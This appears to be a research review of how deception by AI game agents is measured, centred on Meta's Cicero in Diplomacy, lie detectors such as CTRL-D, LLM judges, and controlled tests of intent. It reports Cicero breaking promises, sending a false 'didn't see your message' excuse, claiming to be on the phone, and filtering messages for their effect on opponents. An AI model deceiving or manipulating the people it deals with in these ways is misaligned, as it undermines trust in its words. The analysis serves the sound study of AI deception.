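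Cicero has no fixed estimate of how calculating each opponent is, so it spreads its forecast over six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3. The expected scores come from a value network trained through self-play. The network's input includes the board and recent orders but no messages. Other researchers later reused Cicero's value function to detect lies.

The planner therefore assumes that every player has the same goal, which is to score points while staying close to human habit. It treats England and Turkey as differing only in their positions and conversations. In the earlier example, Germany might guard Belgium either to gain a foothold in the west or to keep England off the Continent. Cicero's planner has no variable that would differ between these two cases. If Germany's messages revealed its aim, the imitation model might predict different orders, and that network might even contain some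 trace of the aim, but the planner would receive only new move probabilities.

Bakhtin and colleagues' claim that Cicero infers "beliefs and intentions" is therefore fair only if an intention is a set of moves. On beliefs, the design does carefully account for who has heard what. Cicero forecasts each opponent's moves using only that opponent's conversation with Cicero, so a secret plan with Austria doesn't affect the forecast for France. It then samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and reweights them to allow for deals it never saw. The engineers kept the conversations separate by controlling which text goes into which forecast, and Cicero doesn't work out what France believes.

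Cicero's play can still look like insight into character. In one position, Cicero, as France, is fighting England and has just offered a truce. If England agrees and promises to leave the Channel, Cicero assigns an 85 per cent probability to the English fleet withdrawing and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero assigns about a 90 per cent probability to an English attack and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

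Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero does not explicitly predict whether a message is deceptive. It combines what people usually do after a message like England's with what would benefit England, and it rejects plans that would leave it exposed. A spectator might still conclude that Cicero had judged England's sincerity each time.

### What a promise is worth to Cicero

Cicero chooses its own orders by a similar rule, picking the action a with the highest value of u(a) + λ log τ(a), where λ is 0.003. The score u runs from 0 to 1 and averages one-seventh across the seven players in a game.

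Suppose Cicero has promised to support England and, given the conversation, the imitation model rates keeping the promise nine times as likely as breaking it. With everyone else's orders held fixed, keeping it earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066. Cicero breaks the promise if doing so would raise its expected score by more than that. At odds of 99 to 1, the bonus would still be only 0.014.

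These amounts are small on a Diplomacy board. In the earlier scoring example, the leader's 12 centres earned about 44 per cent of the points. Taking one more centre from the weakest rival would raise that share to about 49 per cent, so a 13 per cent chance of gaining that centre is enough to outweigh the promise.

Cicero also predicts that other players will keep promises more often than it does itself. If the gain from breaking the promise is 0.02, Cicero breaks it every time. When it forecasts a human player in the same situation, averaging over its six values of λ, it gives that player a 47 per cent chance of breaking it. (This leaves out an adjustment that raises or lowers λ with the uncertainty of the position.) Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately set λ low for Cicero's own moves so that conversation would inform its predictions of other players, while Cicero remained free to depart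 from human habits that would lose it points.

Unlike a human player, Cicero doesn't consider what the betrayal does to the friendship. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and didn't model the effect on relationships over the rest of the game. Because the value network doesn't take messages as input, a victim's anger affects its estimate only to the extent that the new position and the recent orders make retaliation likely. Cicero would keep faith with England for three years if no better move came up, and an observer could mistake this for valuing the alliance.

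The prediction claim about Cicero doesn't need to be inferred from its play, because its rule for choosing orders defines its goal as a higher expected score, with a slight preference for the orders people would choose.

### Choosing letters by their effect

Cicero's draft messages must pass several filters before they are sent. One uses 16 classifiers to detect nonsense, and it rejected about 53 per cent of drafts in the league games. Another drops a draft if sending it would make Cicero's intended orders look less likely. In testing, this filter caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan, but there were only 20 of these among 1,013 messages. In a separate test on 126 positions, experts judged 93 per cent of unfiltered messages consistent with the plan. We should therefore expect Cicero to send some false messages by accident.

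The value filter is the filter most relevant to manipulation. Cicero drafts eight messages, forecasts how the recipient would move after reading each one, and calculates the expected score of its planned orders against each forecast. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and picks at random from the rest. Brown and colleagues set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15 per cent of the time.

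Suppose Cicero is about to attack Munich, and its draft messages to Germany include two true ones. One mentions that Cicero's army is heading east, and the other discusses England's fleet. The first would probably lead Germany to defend Munich, so it is likely to be among the three drafts that Cicero discards. Germany then leaves Munich open, even though Cicero has told it nothing false.

Whether this is manipulation depends on intent and covertness. The filter fairly clearly meets the test for intent that Ward and colleagues applied to Bob's garage. If all eight drafts had the same effect on Germany's orders, the filter wouldn't remove any of them, so it removes drafts because of their effect. Brown and colleagues write that two of their filters explicitly choose messages that will, among other things, "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". The influence is also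 covert in the sense that Germany never sees the discarded drafts, although no Diplomacy player expects to see a rival's drafts.

I would say only that the filter manipulates in a thin sense, as any tactful diplomat does by leaving things out. It discards bad drafts but doesn't search for the most effective one, and it considers only the current turn. It also can't aim at a false belief as such, because it forecasts moves without representing what Germany believes or whether that belief is true. The use claim also holds only in a thin sense. Forecasts of the other players shape Cicero's messages, through both the filter and the choice of what to ask for, but they predict moves and don't model what anyone wants.

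Brown and colleagues discuss manipulation as a risk of this kind of technology, but they consider the risk limited in Cicero's case because its intents cover only plans in a board game. They contrast Cicero with a system that persuades people to give up their money.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues disputed both statements in *AI Deception*, a 2023 preprint that *Patterns* published in 2024. They reviewed the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar".

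The team argues that Cicero's falsehoods were accidents or changes of plan. It admits in its paper that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the game. Because Cicero constantly recomputes its intents, a promise that was honest when sent can also turn false. Some of the examples in *AI Deception* are harder to reconcile with this defence than others.

The most serious case comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. *AI Deception* calls this premeditated deception, and argues that Cicero made the plan with Germany before its promise to England, so it can't have changed its mind.

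The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero befriended England sincerely and turned on it later, but others remain possible. Cicero replans after every message, so its plan may have switched away from the attack and back again. In the league's fast games, the team also ran a separate machine for each correspondent, and Brown and colleagues note that messages could be slightly out of date with respect to talks with other players. The machine writing to England may have been using a plan from before Germany's latest message. Or the dialogue model may have contradicted its intent and the filter missed it, as it missed about a third of such drafts in testing. A conditional promise ("if anyone invades") is also hard to represent in Cicero's intents, which are plain lists of orders.

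None of these explanations is especially likely on its own, and we can't tell from the transcript which is right. We could tell from a record of Cicero's intents, which would show whether the attack was already in the plan when Cicero wrote to England, so that the letter contradicted the plan, or whether the plan changed afterward.

Cicero's published design has no component that could choose a false alliance as the first step of a later attack. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and it doesn't search for lies that would make those orders work better. The value filter comes closest to what the critics describe. If Cicero had already decided to attack England, the filter would have scored drafts that alarmed England badly, and a reassuring draft would have been more likely to pass. This biases Cicero towards lulling a victim within one turn, which Meta leaves out when it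 describes Cicero as honest.

The examples of betrayal are easier to explain. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Both examples fit an agent that intends to keep a promise when it writes it, but will break it for a gain of less than one per cent of the points. Such agreements also cover several turns, while Cicero's planner never commits to more than one turn.

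When Russia asked for an explanation, Cicero said it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray it. Cicero's planner may have forecast a Russian attack, but it passes only orders to the dialogue model, not its reasons for choosing them. The dialogue model wrote what a person in Austria's position might have written, which could match the planner's reasons only by luck. Brown and colleagues say their dialogue model was bad at explaining the reasoning behind a set of actions.

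In the last example, Cicero said something plainly false. Its servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* suggests that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The team knew that the model tended to invent details about its personal life, because players in the training data often chat about theirs. To reduce this, they had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "internet" and "timezone", but the filter didn't catch the girlfriend message. Meta itself decided to pretend that a person was playing, because the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human.

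This dispute is partly about definitions. Under the loose definition in *AI Deception*, a regular pattern of dropped promises can count as deception even if no one planned it. Calling the deception "premeditated" makes a claim about purpose that the transcripts don't establish. Lewis's statement is also too strong, because Cicero attacks allies to raise its expected score and so intends the attack in any ordinary sense. Only the further claim, that it made the promise in order to set up the attack, lacks evidence.

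### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, noticed a different pattern. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising behaviour in AI systems, he recalls that Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans. When it had decided to attack a player, or to do something else that player would dislike, it often stopped writing to them.

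According to Zijlstra, Cicero went silent because every honest draft gave away something harmful, so the strategic filter rejected them all. This doesn't quite match the published version of the filter, which discards three drafts out of eight, but the other filters may have removed the remaining five. Cicero's rules for starting conversations may also have contributed. After the first two years of a game, one rule prompted it to write to any player it initially planned to cooperate with, such as by supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. That rule wouldn't apply to a player it was about to attack, so Cicero would have had one less reason to write. Whichever explanation is right, a player who noticed the silence could have learned to treat it as a warning.

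On the next turn, Cicero would often open with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't try it twice on the same player. The victim often forgave the move as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, but by then Cicero had a better position.

If a person did this, we would call it a deliberate trick. Zijlstra thinks Cicero said it because people in the training data often say it after a silence. That explains well where the sentence came from, but it may not fully explain why Cicero sent it. An apology that makes the recipient's forecast moves friendlier would score well in the value filter, and the filter doesn't check whether the apology is true. The check against the plan wouldn't catch it either, because it compares drafts with Cicero's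 current orders and the excuse is about the previous turn.

The excuse is a stronger case of deception than the phone call because it was false, recurred, and benefited Cicero. To find out whether Cicero selected it for its effect, a researcher would need to check how often the value filter rejected drafts on those turns and what those drafts contained.

### Twenty-four games with players who knew

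In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often Cicero broke its word, which Zijlstra's memories and the transcripts in *AI Deception* don't show. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a program. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as a lie or not. Before negotiating, they entered the moves they planned to make.

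To let a computer compare words with moves, the researchers converted the English into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. Annotators applied it to 8,878 utterances from earlier human games and found that about half of the utterances contained nothing about moves. The team then trained a parser on these annotations. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, so it still made many mistakes.

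The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move but didn't include it in their final orders. They counted a successful persuasion when a player made a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in the player's initial plan. The initial plan was what a person had entered before talking or, for Cicero, the intent that the researchers logged.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Suggestions that succeeded |
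|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they did to each other, but the counts are small, with 53 messages from Cicero to people and 35 between people. When an expert checked about 4,800 messages, the detector had found 20 of the 28 real cases and raised 19 false alarms. It also misses lies about anything other than moves. For example, one Italian player insincerely assured Turkey of an alliance against Austria, which no order on the board could show to be a lie. Since people often lie about relationships, the real gap between them and Cicero may be wider.

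Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deception even if the player changed plans and didn't say so. The figures therefore support "largely honest" as a description of Cicero's behaviour, but they are not enough to decide between the team's explanation of its lapses and the one in *AI Deception*.

The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1 per cent of those from other people. They knew a program was in the game and were fairly good at identifying it by the end, which may have made them suspicious of everything it wrote. They weren't good at spotting lies in general, and correctly identified five among the 2,276 messages that people sent each other.

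Players also lied more to Cicero than to people, marking 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies and 45 of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7 and 0.6 per cent of all messages that people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, they are roughly 5.3 and 2.0 per cent, a smaller but still clear difference. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it held no grudges. Cicero's planner does ignore the long-term effect of talk on relationships, which gives that belief some support.

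Even players' own labels don't reliably identify deception. In a sample from four games, senders had marked 75 messages as lies, but an expert agreed on only three. The expert also found 13 deceptive messages that the senders hadn't marked as lies. Some players were honest when they wrote but broke their word later, and the team defends Cicero on the same grounds.

Cicero's design may explain its low rate of persuasion. It asks for moves that the recipient is already fairly likely to make, and the measure doesn't count a move as persuasion if the recipient had planned it anyway. A person who talks a reluctant ally into something new does get credit. The measure also can't show that a suggestion caused the change, because a third player may have made the same suggestion.

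### Whether the talking mattered

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it were only as skilled as the human players. The comparison by country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Italy, it finished with 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people.

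If Cicero is a skilled manipulator, it should win fewer centres when its messages are restricted. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four were silent. In a third of the games, the three wrote ordinary English. In another third, only messages about game actions went through, and in the rest, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

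The content of the messages made almost no difference. Sending only messages about moves gained 0.2 more supply centres than sending random letters (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), and ordinary English was no better. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres.

This is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need eloquence to beat copies of itself, but much weaker evidence about its games against people. Cicero is hard to persuade because it plans around expected scores and gives limited weight to the messages it reads. The table above shows that people failed to persuade it too.

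Brown and colleagues had already found that the choice of opponent can distort such tests. Against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero scored 32 per cent, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50 per cent. Removing the intents and filters slightly raised the score, because more messages got through. In the training data, long friendly exchanges go with friendly moves, so the imitators responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. An observer could easily have concluded that the talkative version was skilled at manipulation.

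The league games offer a little evidence about how Cicero's messages affected people. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero would have given before any talk each turn with those it gave at the end. Talking raised the number of supported moves it coordinated with another player from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players in the same games managed 3.5. So Cicero's messages did help it work with people, though less than people's messages helped them. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten more games in which Cicero could write to people only about moves. If it kept winning at the same rate, that would suggest its victories didn't depend on charm or deceit.

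## Scoring lies, promises and tactics in game records

Jonathan May, who worked on the 24 games between Cicero and people, asked in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), "How much deception is the AI model doing?" Answering with a number requires deciding which of the roughly 27,000 messages in those games were deceptive. Researchers have relied on the sender's own report, whether the sender's orders matched the message, whether a lie would have benefited the sender, and another language model's judgment. These methods measure different things, but researchers tend to call all of them deception.

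### Lies marked by the people who told them

The best labels come from games without AI players. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues recruited Diplomacy players, from beginners to some top-ranked players, for twelve online games. Players messaged each other through a bot that held each message until the sender marked it as truthful or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they thought it was a lie.

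Peskov and colleagues told players that lying typically means saying something you know is false in an attempt to deceive the listener. They allowed only two labels, truth or lie, and counted a message that mixed the two as a lie, because the true part may help to hide the false one. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, plus $24 for winning and $10 for telling the most lies that others believed. The $10 prize could have tempted someone to mark every message as a lie, so the researchers monitored the games live and found that nobody marked more than about a fifth of their messages as lies.

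Of the 17,289 messages, the senders marked 842 as lies, or about 5 per cent. Recipients suspected about as many messages, but mostly the wrong ones. In the games that the researchers set aside for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies. (The paper also says that people spot 93.9 per cent of lies, which these counts contradict.)

If players label each message as true or a lie before sending it, the labels can separate planned deceit from a change of mind, which the orders alone can't do. A player who means a promise marks it as true, and the label doesn't change even if the player attacks the next day. The labels also cover lies about things other than moves. In one game, Italy told Germany, "I'm honest with you because I sincerely thought of us as partners", and marked the message as a lie, but Germany believed it.

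Players can still apply the labels carelessly or disagree about what they cover. When Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to mark their lies in the Cicero games, an expert disputed most of the marks. But Peskov and colleagues argue that senders have to supply the label, because nobody else knows accurately what they intended.

No AI agent labels its lies as these human players did. Cicero's logged intents show which moves it planned, but not whether it took a statement to be false. A researcher could ask a language-model agent to mark which of its messages are lies, but the same network would produce both the messages and the marks. We trust the human players' marks because people usually know when they are lying, and these players had little reason to hide their lies from the researchers and a small reward for admitting them. A language model might instead mark the messages that a typical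 reader would call lies, even if their falsity had no influence on how it wrote them. To check the marks, the researcher would need an independent measure of what the model took to be true, which is what the marks were meant to provide.

Peskov and colleagues also trained programs to predict the senders' marks. Words such as "sincerely" and "frankly" were associated with lies, and "dude" and "man" with the truth. Their best program, which also used earlier messages and the players' relative strength, caught 38 of the 207 lies, nearly as many as the recipients did. These cues reflect the habits of a particular group of human players, and an AI agent may write "sincerely" in every message, whether or not it is lying.

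### Offers that would pay as deceptions

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the state of the board as well as the text of the messages. Its detector, CTRL-D, looks for offers that are too good to be true. It converts a message into a formal proposal made up of the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises in return. It then uses Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's expected score, to compare the proposal with what might happen if one of the players did something else.

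Call the recipient i and the sender j. Let âᵢ and âⱼ be their orders under the proposal, and let aᵢ and aⱼ be the orders they might give instead. If uᵢ and uⱼ are their expected scores, CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the recipient gains by going along with the proposal if the sender keeps the promise. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what the sender gains from the recipient going along if the sender breaks the promise.

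This example uses the French promise to support an English attack on Belgium. It assumes that without the promise, England would have moved its fleet into the English Channel, towards France, and that France is tempted to take Munich. The expected scores in this table are invented.

| England's order | France's order | England's score | France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Belgium | Support the attack | 0.20 | not needed |
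| Enter the Channel | Support the attack | 0.16 | not needed |
| Attack Belgium | Take Munich | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Enter the Channel | Take Munich | not needed | 0.20 |

The bait is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, so the offer is attractive to England. The switch is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06, so England does worse if France breaks its word. The edge is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, so France does better by taking Munich while the English fleet is busy in Belgium.

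None of these numbers depends on what France was planning. If France had meant to support the attack, the board, the offer and the temptation would have been the same, and so would the bait, switch and edge. For example, in the one false alarm in CTRL-D's main test, Germany could have profited, at least in the short term, from breaking a deal it had offered Russia, but it kept its side.

CTRL-D decides by feeding these values and a numerical representation of the message's text into a small neural network. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained this network on messages from Peskov's games. Experts had written out the negotiations in formal notation for 344 of the training messages, including 59 lies, and a program did the same for another 1,500. The team then tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which their senders had marked as lies.

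In the results below, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Peskov's best program | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama, judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparing promised and predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

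CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed 61 other lies. With so few flags, the 95 per cent interval for its precision runs from about 0.75 to nearly 1. The researchers had wanted high recall, because they meant the tool to make players pause over doubtful offers, but it caught fewer than a quarter of the lies.

Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that CTRL-D could score, so better parsing wouldn't help much with them. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted all 842 marked lies by keyword and found that only 286 contained words such as "support", "move" or "attack". In others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or withheld information.

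The Llama baselines used Llama 3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model. For direct judgement, the model received the board, the messages and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders, and judged whether the sender was being deceptive. It flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages, with a precision barely better than the 0.08 expected from random flagging, since 8 per cent of the messages were lies. In the other version, the model compared the promised orders with the predicted ones, and a message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders differed. That rule is too crude for Diplomacy, where a player often has several reasonable moves. Newer and larger models might perform much better.

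The comparison doesn't include a version of CTRL-D that reads the text without the bait, switch and edge, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from the value of the offers and how much from the phrasing of human liars. This matters for AI agents because their offers can be valued in the same way, but they may not phrase lies as humans do.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried CTRL-D on Meta's archive of 40,000 games, in which nobody had marked the lies. Human reviewers checked the flagged messages against the sender's final orders, and precision fell to 0.727. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier one, because the reviewers counted every broken proposal as a lie, including honest changes of plan. Duffy and colleagues similarly compare promises with orders to count the promises that language-model agents break.

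A high CTRL-D score is therefore evidence that an offer would benefit the agent making it as a deception, not that the agent intended to deceive. Even if an agent broke its most tempting promises most often, this wouldn't show intent, because an opportunist would do the same. An agent's choice among several possible offers could be stronger evidence. An honest France would choose the offer that served it best if both sides carried it out, while a deceptive France would choose the one that served it best if only England did. A long record of the agent's choices in positions where these two offers differ would help show whether it made offers in order to deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't run this test, which would also need an agent skilled enough to tell the two offers apart.

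### Language models as judges

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) counts eight tactics rather than lies: discussing moves, passing on information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, sharing personal thoughts, paying compliments and offering reassurance. The 4,000 human games contained far too much text for people to read, so the researchers used a language model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge to label every message.

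To check the judge, three of the authors labelled 128 messages. Their agreement with each other was 0.678, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B, given instructions and examples, matched the authors' labels more closely than two other models did, and crowd workers did markedly worse. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognise, while personal thoughts were harder.

Such agreement shows that the judge reads a message much as a person would, but it doesn't show whether the writer was sincere. For example, any competent judge would label a message that begins "You, sir, are a terrific ally" as a compliment, but one such message in Peskov's games is marked as a lie.

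All eight tactics correlated positively with the number of supply centres a player gained in a year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, and discussing moves had the highest. But players who write more use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues controlled for the amount of writing, discussing moves and building rapport still correlated with gains, while reassurance, personal thoughts and information about others correlated with losses. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, most clearly at five or six centres. This difference could partly reflect success rather than cause it, because a player with good prospects attracts more allies to write to. Programs that predicted gains from the tactics were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 50 per cent.

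To compare models with people, the researchers took 1,000 moments from the human games and had three language models each reply to the last message. They then measured how far each model's average mix of tactics was from the human one. Magistral, the largest of the three at 24 billion parameters, was the closest. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the furthest. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than the human players did. The humans hedged, teased and joked, while the models mostly made firm proposals.

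About a day of further training on messages from successful human players brought all three models closer to the human mix. If so little training can change an agent's style, its style is poor evidence of its goals. The models wrote only single replies and never played a game, so we don't know whether writing more like a person would have helped them win.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) used a judge to study players with a clear reason to deceive. They had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few secret impostors kill crewmates while the crewmates complete tasks and vote to eject suspects. The game provides some evidence that Diplomacy lacks, because the software records who the impostors are and what everyone did, so a researcher can check an alibi against the log. But as Peskov and colleagues point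 out, in hidden-role games, who has to deceive is set in advance. A Diplomacy player can choose each time whether to lie or be honest, and with whom.

In this study, Google's Gemini sorted 34,882 utterances by speech act, meaning what a speaker does by saying something. It classed 98 per cent as directives, which try to get the listener to do something. Impostors made slightly more statements of fact, such as denials and explanations, than crewmates (1.7 against 0.5 per cent).

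On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders 72 per cent of the time, as often as the coders agreed with each other. But when Milkowski and Weninger ran it three times on the full set, it gave the same label in all three runs to only 40.9 per cent of utterances. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 98 per cent were directives. If every run had classed 98 per cent as directives, at most 6 per cent of utterances could have received another label in any run, so at least 94 per cent would have matched. For only 40.9 per cent to match, the runs must have averaged at least about 20 per cent non-directives. The 98 per cent could still be right as a majority vote over the three runs, but it would not show how often Gemini changed its answer. Random errors would tend to shrink a difference between impostors and crewmates rather than create one, so the small excess of factual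 statements may be real, though its size is much less certain.

The judge was more consistent about types of deception, giving identical labels to 87.2 per cent of utterances. It classed 91.2 per cent of the deceptive ones as equivocation, which is vague language that misleads without being strictly false, and 2.2 per cent as false statements. Neither type was reliably linked to winning. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But every ejection follows a discussion, so players have more chances to equivocate in games with more ejections.

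A judge can't tell from a vague sentence alone whether the speaker is hiding something. The study's example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", which an innocent crewmate could say truthfully. Milkowski and Weninger applied the same labels to the speech of crewmates, who have no killing to conceal, so that speech could serve as a baseline. The useful measure would be how much more often impostors equivocate than crewmates under the same suspicion.

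### Anecdotes, controls and the ape-language studies

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of *Blood on the Clocktower*, in which a hidden evil team tries to outlast a larger good team. Each team consisted of copies of one model. GPT-6 Astra rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that corresponds to winning about 92 per cent of games. The rating measures skill at the whole game, because a model can win by deceiving well on the evil team or by reasoning well on the good one.

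In one of the "brilliant secret schemes" Patel describes, Astra's evil leader was pretending to be an investigator. A teammate privately called itself "expendable" and suggested that the leader accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, discovered that it really had been evil, and trusted the leader until evil won. This is better evidence than most such stories because the private message shows that the teammate proposed the sacrifice before it happened. But Patel chose the game because it was impressive. We don't learn how often evil players volunteer to be accused, how often this backfires, or whether they also do it when their team has nothing to gain.

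In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about research on AI scheming. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were quick to credit the animals with human abilities. In the most famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed about the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming have the same weaknesses: they make too much of single transcripts, often lack control conditions, and describe what a model did in terms of beliefs and desires.

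Researchers can avoid relying on anecdotes by counting every case. Peskov's count includes the other 16,447 messages as well as the 842 lies, and the count for CTRL-D includes 61 misses as well as 19 successes. But counting doesn't supply the missing controls, as the ape studies found. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Herbert Terrace and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs made by a chimpanzee called Nim. Some signs tended to appear in particular positions, which looked like the beginnings of grammar. Videotapes then showed that most of Nim's signing followed a prompt from his teacher. A larger count wouldn't have revealed this, because it didn't include what the teacher was doing.

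The prompt and the other players' letters can cue a language-model agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent reassures its victims before 80 per cent of its attacks. This is little evidence that it uses reassurance to set up attacks if it also reassures 80 per cent of the players it leaves alone, or if it reassures whoever has just written to it anxiously. A researcher can check both possibilities in the transcript, but has to change the prompt and run the games again to find out what the prompt contributes.

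Counting also does little to correct loaded wording, because the results use the same labels. Milkowski and Weninger attribute their agents' vagueness to the pressures of training rather than "deliberate manipulation", yet they also call the impostors "strategic misleaders". The work on CTRL-D counts a message in Peskov's games as a "lie" if its sender marked it as one, and a promise in Meta's games as a "lie" if the sender's orders broke it. A plain label such as "promised support, then ordered something else" would describe a broken promise of support exactly and leave open whether the player had planned to break it.

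## Controlled experiments that change the game or the other players

In a game record, several possible reasons for a letter often occur together. France reassures Germany when France has an army on the border, Munich is badly defended and Germany has just written anxiously, so any of these could be the reason. An experimenter can change one of them, leave the others alone and replay the turn. Language models often answer the same prompt in different ways, so it takes many replays to tell a real effect from chance. If France's letters differ by more than chance would explain, the experimenter knows that the change caused the difference.

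Experiments can separate explanations that people seriously argue about. For example, they can help determine whether France wrote to prepare an attack or simply because Germany had asked for reassurance. However, they don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

### Would the agent still write the letter?

Ward and colleagues' test of intention, used earlier to show that Bob wanted the insurance money, can also be run as an experiment. The experimenter guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent still acts.

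Suppose France writes to Germany promising that its army in Burgundy will stay put, and Germany leaves Munich empty. To test whether France wrote in order to keep Munich empty, the experimenter restarts the game from just before the letter and tells France that Germany already thinks the border is safe and has submitted final orders that leave Munich empty. If France no longer sends the letter, keeping Munich empty was part of its reason for writing. If France still sends it, it had some other sufficient reason or was following a habit.

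An agent may have several reasons at once. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. France may likewise want both an empty Munich and a friendly Germany next year. The experimenter then has to secure combinations of outcomes to find the smallest set that makes the letter pointless. Five candidate outcomes give 31 combinations, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

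In one trial of the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another trial, the prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user said "banana" but kept hinting if the user said "apple", a control which showed that it wasn't reacting to just any fruit.

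In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test gave the wrong answer here, implying that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or led it to favor being harmless over being helpful.

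The same thing could happen in Diplomacy, because a sentence saying that Germany's orders are final also draws France's attention to Munich. The experimenter therefore needs a control sentence that mentions Munich without saying whether Germany's orders are final. In an invented example, France sends the reassurance in 48 of 60 ordinary replays, in 45 of 60 with the control sentence, and in 15 of 60 when it knows that Germany's orders are final. The drop from 45 to 15 would be good evidence that France usually wrote to keep Munich empty.

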